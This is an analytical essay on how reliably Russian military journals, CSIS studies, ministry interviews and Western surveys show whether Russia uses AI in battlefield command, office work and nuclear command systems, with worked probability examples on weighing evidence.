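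Much of the software that front-line units adopted came instead from civilian engineers and volunteers. One example is Glaz/Groza, a program of unknown origin dating from about 2023, which turns a drone's video into coordinates and calculates the artillery's aim. CSIS reports that it cut the time from detecting a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes. Military writers had wanted to shorten that time all along, but their articles were a poor guide to the equipment that did it. Similarly, a proposal to use AI in missile warning suggests that specialists worry about the volume of radar data, but it is weak evidence that a warning centre runs a neural network.

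Complaints in the journals are better evidence of what is in service than proposals are, since an author has little reason to invent a weakness in his own forces, except perhaps to win funding for a project. According to CSIS, Russian military scholars admitted by early 2025 that the ministry still had no full system for managing drones and was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine. If Zhuravlev's argument for neural networks is read as a complaint, it suggests that the radars he knew did not yet have them, though he may not have known every radar.

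### Ten years of journals

Puranen and Kukkola, of the Finnish National Defence University, collected Russian articles from a database of military and security periodicals, covering 1 January 2014 to 14 October 2024. They added foreign-policy journals, official documents, leaders' statements and news reports. They marked the references to AI, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into seven "core assumptions" of Russian military thought. This method is good at finding recurring ideas but less good at showing how many authors hold them, because the study gives no counts. It probably also hides some disagreements.

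The first assumption is that AI will "intellectualise" command. The writers expect it to help commanders assess a situation, and also to forecast military threats and improve the planning of arms purchases. They give it a supporting role and do not usually endorse merging human and machine judgement, whereas Chinese authors expect the two to form a "hybrid intelligence". The Russian preference for leaving decisions to humans therefore extends beyond nuclear weapons.

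Another assumption is that AI changes strategic stability, partly through its effects on nuclear command and early warning. Puranen and Kukkola cite six works for this, one of them a 2016 article from a foreign-policy journal. That is thin support for a general claim about Russian military thinking, and the claim concerns how AI might affect the nuclear balance, not what Russia has installed. Puranen and Kukkola also find that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than an opportunity, so articles on AI and strategic stability may be better evidence of fear of American systems than of Russian plans.

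Puranen and Kukkola warn that the debates "do not entirely align" with how the armed forces and the defence ministry prepare for war. Before 2022, military writers argued that armed struggle was becoming less central to war and that superiority in information would decide future conflicts, while the ministry kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and for nuclear deterrence. Neither the futuristic articles nor the plans for limited wars prepared Russia for the large conventional war that followed its invasion of Ukraine. Nuclear deterrence remained part of the ministry's planning throughout, which suggests that nuclear planning responds slowly to debates in the journals.

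A Russian article also carries less authority than a comparable Chinese text. In China, the army and Communist Party leadership define the official view of how war is changing, while Russian authors still dispute the terms.

### What the ministry has put into use

Kateryna Bondar's 2026 study for CSIS uses sources closer to the equipment, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and groups connected with engineers and volunteers who develop military software. For the higher levels of command, however, the study relies largely on official publications, including the military journals. Bondar warns that public information gives only a limited basis for judging how much AI the military has deployed in its command systems.

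In the official vision, AI would be an "intelligent component" of the command system. It would forecast figures such as the depth and speed of an advance and the likely losses, and use them to draw up alternative plans for both sides. The commander would choose among them. Image recognition has advanced the most, helped by Platform-GNS, a software kit for training neural networks that defence companies and ministry organisations can use for free. Text analysis and staff work lagged far behind, even though commanders spend over 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents.

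CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The state research institutes are good at building missiles and other familiar hardware but lack the people and methods for modern software, which makes it even harder for developers to find out what users need. The standards also do not properly cover cybersecurity or data exchange between systems.

Luzin described similar problems in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, an essay apparently written before the 2022 invasion. The ministry's main institute for automated command was then offering a researcher in applied mathematics 30,000 to 40,000 roubles a month, or about $400 to $540. The ministry partly made up for the shortage of specialists with conscripted graduates. Luzin judged that automating whole command processes was still purely theoretical.

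Part of this picture is already out of date. Deputy defence minister Shcherbinin said in his November 2026 interview that more than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies had access to a language model on the ministry's confidential network (Kommersant, *More than 2,000 people gain access to the defence ministry's language model*, 2026). The model searches laws and regulations, summarises them and drafts short briefing notes. The ministry is also building a store of internal documents for the model to use, and plans to add the minister's orders and service manuals. Zvezda, the ministry's television channel, reports that on a single day more than 1,400 people used a separate system for working with documents.

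CSIS had expected the military to combine language models with document stores in this way. But these are office tasks, where a user can check a summary against the regulation. A proposed plan of attack is harder to check, so the low rating for text analysis may still hold for combat planning.

RIA Novosti quotes Shcherbinin as calling AI "a key factor" in achieving military advantage. According to Kommersant, the type of system that is partly in combat trials combines data from sensors, open sources and satellites into a constantly updated model of the situation. It can recommend targets, and then weapons, by comparing speed, range, accuracy and cost. This supports the view that the AI advises commanders and does not decide for them. However, Shcherbinin's examples were products of the American companies Palantir and Anduril, so Russian troops may not have all of these functions. Kommersant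 does not report an error rate or how often commanders accept the advice.

Kommersant reports that the ministry can also run what it calls military-technical experiments with technology that its rules do not yet allow into general use. It may limit the users and set aside a separate part of the network. Afterwards, officials assess the risks and set requirements. When a Russian official says that an AI system is in trials, ordinary units may therefore still have no permission to use it.

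Shcherbinin also said that the ministry used to hand new digital systems entirely to defence companies but now wants to build the most important ones itself, according to Kommersant's *Defence ministry to take on IT development critical to the army* (2026). Under the old arrangement, an officer could easily publish a proposal for a system without helping to build it. If the ministry's own specialists start writing the software, their articles may become a better guide to it, or they may stop publishing.

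### From the battlefield to nuclear command

All of this evidence concerns conventional forces or office work. CSIS does not examine nuclear command, and the reports of Shcherbinin's interview do not mention it.

The best reason to expect similar systems in the strategic nuclear forces is historical. Luzin writes that Soviet work on automated command began in the 1950s alongside the missile programme, and that systems for aviation, the navy and the ground forces followed between the 1960s and the 1980s. The missile forces could come first again. But the early systems followed fixed rules, while much of the recent progress in Ukraine has come from neural networks, which need examples to learn from.

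A Russian officer quoted by CSIS said that Russian forces strike roughly 300 targets a day. At that rate, the military could record over 100,000 strikes a year and label each with its result. For such data, nuclear command has only exercises and simulations.

Nuclear command equipment also stays in service for a long time. The ASBU's fifth generation, which the ministry expected to last for decades, was in testing five years before Burenok's article appeared. That article and most of the others on AI came too late to influence the original design, though they could influence a later upgrade.

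Battlefield software is updated in a way that would be unacceptable for launch orders. Soldiers can report a fault in Svod, the set of digital services for troops, by secure telephone, messenger or chatbot, and the developer then corrects it and releases an update to every user, Shcherbinin told Kommersant. A faulty update to the ASBU could cut off missile units, so engineers would have to test each update at length. Secrecy also makes the ASBU harder to study from outside. Bondar's account of battlefield software is so detailed because it draws on volunteers' Telegram discussions, and volunteers presumably do not discuss the ASBU there.

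Secrecy rules probably also keep the new language model away from nuclear plans. It can work with documents marked "for official use", a restriction below the grades of Russian state secret, while target lists would be among the country's most secret papers. The rocket forces' headquarters may already have access to the model for ordinary paperwork, since it handles regulations and reports like any other headquarters, but Kommersant does not list the 35 bodies. Image recognition could also spread from drones to the cameras that guard missile bases, because a truck looks much the same in images from both.

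The obstacles probably apply to the rocket forces more than the achievements do, because the rocket forces depend on the same ministry and recruit programmers from the same labour market. The institutes' bias towards hardware may affect them less, since these institutes are good at missile work, but that skill does not help in developing neural networks.

According to Zvezda, Shcherbinin said that platforms made up of several AI agents can find as many weaknesses in an information system in minutes as skilled hackers would in a month. This is a reason both to keep new software off the ASBU and to let AI search a copy of its code in a laboratory. Such a search would improve nuclear command without putting any AI into it.

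### Western readings and their sources

Western specialists have drawn different conclusions from the Russian evidence. Samuel Bendett relies heavily on public statements by ministry officials and researchers, and infers from the survival of Perimeter that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems. Katarzyna Zysk, of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, and other scholars argue that Russia may see AI as an asymmetric response to the West, a cheaper alternative to matching its technology. Puranen and Kukkola, who report this argument, add that Russian authors do not often make the connection themselves, so it is largely an interpretation. The argument also fits nuclear command less well than conventional war, because Russia's nuclear arsenal roughly matches the American one.

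Saltini's 2023 report for the European Leadership Network deals directly with nuclear command, but its evidence on Russia is narrow. A table covering five areas, from early warning to secure communication, lists official American and French sources for all five, and official British and Chinese sources for three each. It lists no official Russian sources, and every entry for Russia relies on what the table calls the expert community. Saltini acknowledges that Russia does not disclose details of AI in nuclear command and that analysts often have to interpret officials' remarks.

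The Russian entries draw on Shakirov's bibliography, which the European Leadership Network commissioned for the project. Two entries describe current uses of AI, one in decision support for daily activities and combat management, the other in guarding sites and patrol routes. Both closely resemble classes in the list of tasks for AI in the rocket forces in Matvienko and Uvarov's article. If that list is the source, the table may present a possible use as a current one. A foreign reader who cannot obtain the article cannot check this.

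Other surveys also share sources. Fink uses Burenok and Zarudnitskiy, as do Puranen and Kukkola. Shakirov's bibliography and the Finnish study both include the 2023 article by Protasov, Shirmanov and Radomanov. Puranen and Kukkola also cite Shakirov for the ministry's secret AI concept, and Bendett and Zysk for Russia's state programmes. When several foreign surveys agree, their agreement may rest on only one or two Russian texts.

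Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Russia is building an AI system for nuclear command, then finds an article that proposes it. If such an article would appear 60% of the time when Russia was building the system and 40% of the time when it was not, the chance rises only to 27%. Three surveys that cite the same article add no new evidence, so the chance stays at 27%. A reader who mistook the surveys for three independent articles would put the chance at 46%.

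### Evidence that would count for more

Better evidence would be something that rarely appears unless the system exists, such as a contract. If a contract would become public 30% of the time when Russia was building the system, and a misleading document would look like one 1% of the time when it was not, a single apparent contract would raise the probability that Russia was building the system from 20% to 88%.

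Contracts for nuclear command are secret, so outsiders would mostly have to look for traces of them in company accounts, job advertisements and court disputes between suppliers. Luzin and CSIS already use job advertisements. CSIS found that more than a third of Russian AI vacancies mentioned connecting a language model to stored documents, a technique the ministry has since taken up. If a company that designs the ASBU advertised for engineers to train neural networks, the advertisement would have to mention the ASBU to be a useful clue, because most such companies also make other products.

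Official technical descriptions are easier to find. The ministry did not mention AI in its 2016 account of the ASBU, which is mild evidence that the system contained none at the time, although the ministry may have left out whatever it considered sensitive. A useful description would specify the program's task, whether it learns from data and which step a person still performs. The word "intelligent" alone would show very little, because Russian writers use it loosely.

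Exercises are stronger evidence when someone publishes measurements from them. Tests of the silo guard robot at Kozelsk produced figures, including how quickly it was ready to fire. For command software, the equivalent would be how long a missile division's staff took to reassign targets after losing launchers, with and without the software. A report that a unit had used AI in an exercise would be much weaker evidence, since the tactical command system that reportedly took part in Kavkaz 2016 still failed in the field.

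Statements by the people who build the systems may be the best evidence outsiders can get. When Laptayev described the upgrade of the National Defence Control Centre, he named the customer, the purpose of the AI and a limit on its role. Contractors have an interest in exaggerating what their products can do, so their remarks about limits are usually more credible than their promises. The closest equivalent for missile warning is Anoshko's statement that AI is acceptable for calculations and fault diagnosis, but he was giving his opinion, and it is not clear that his company's stations contain any AI.
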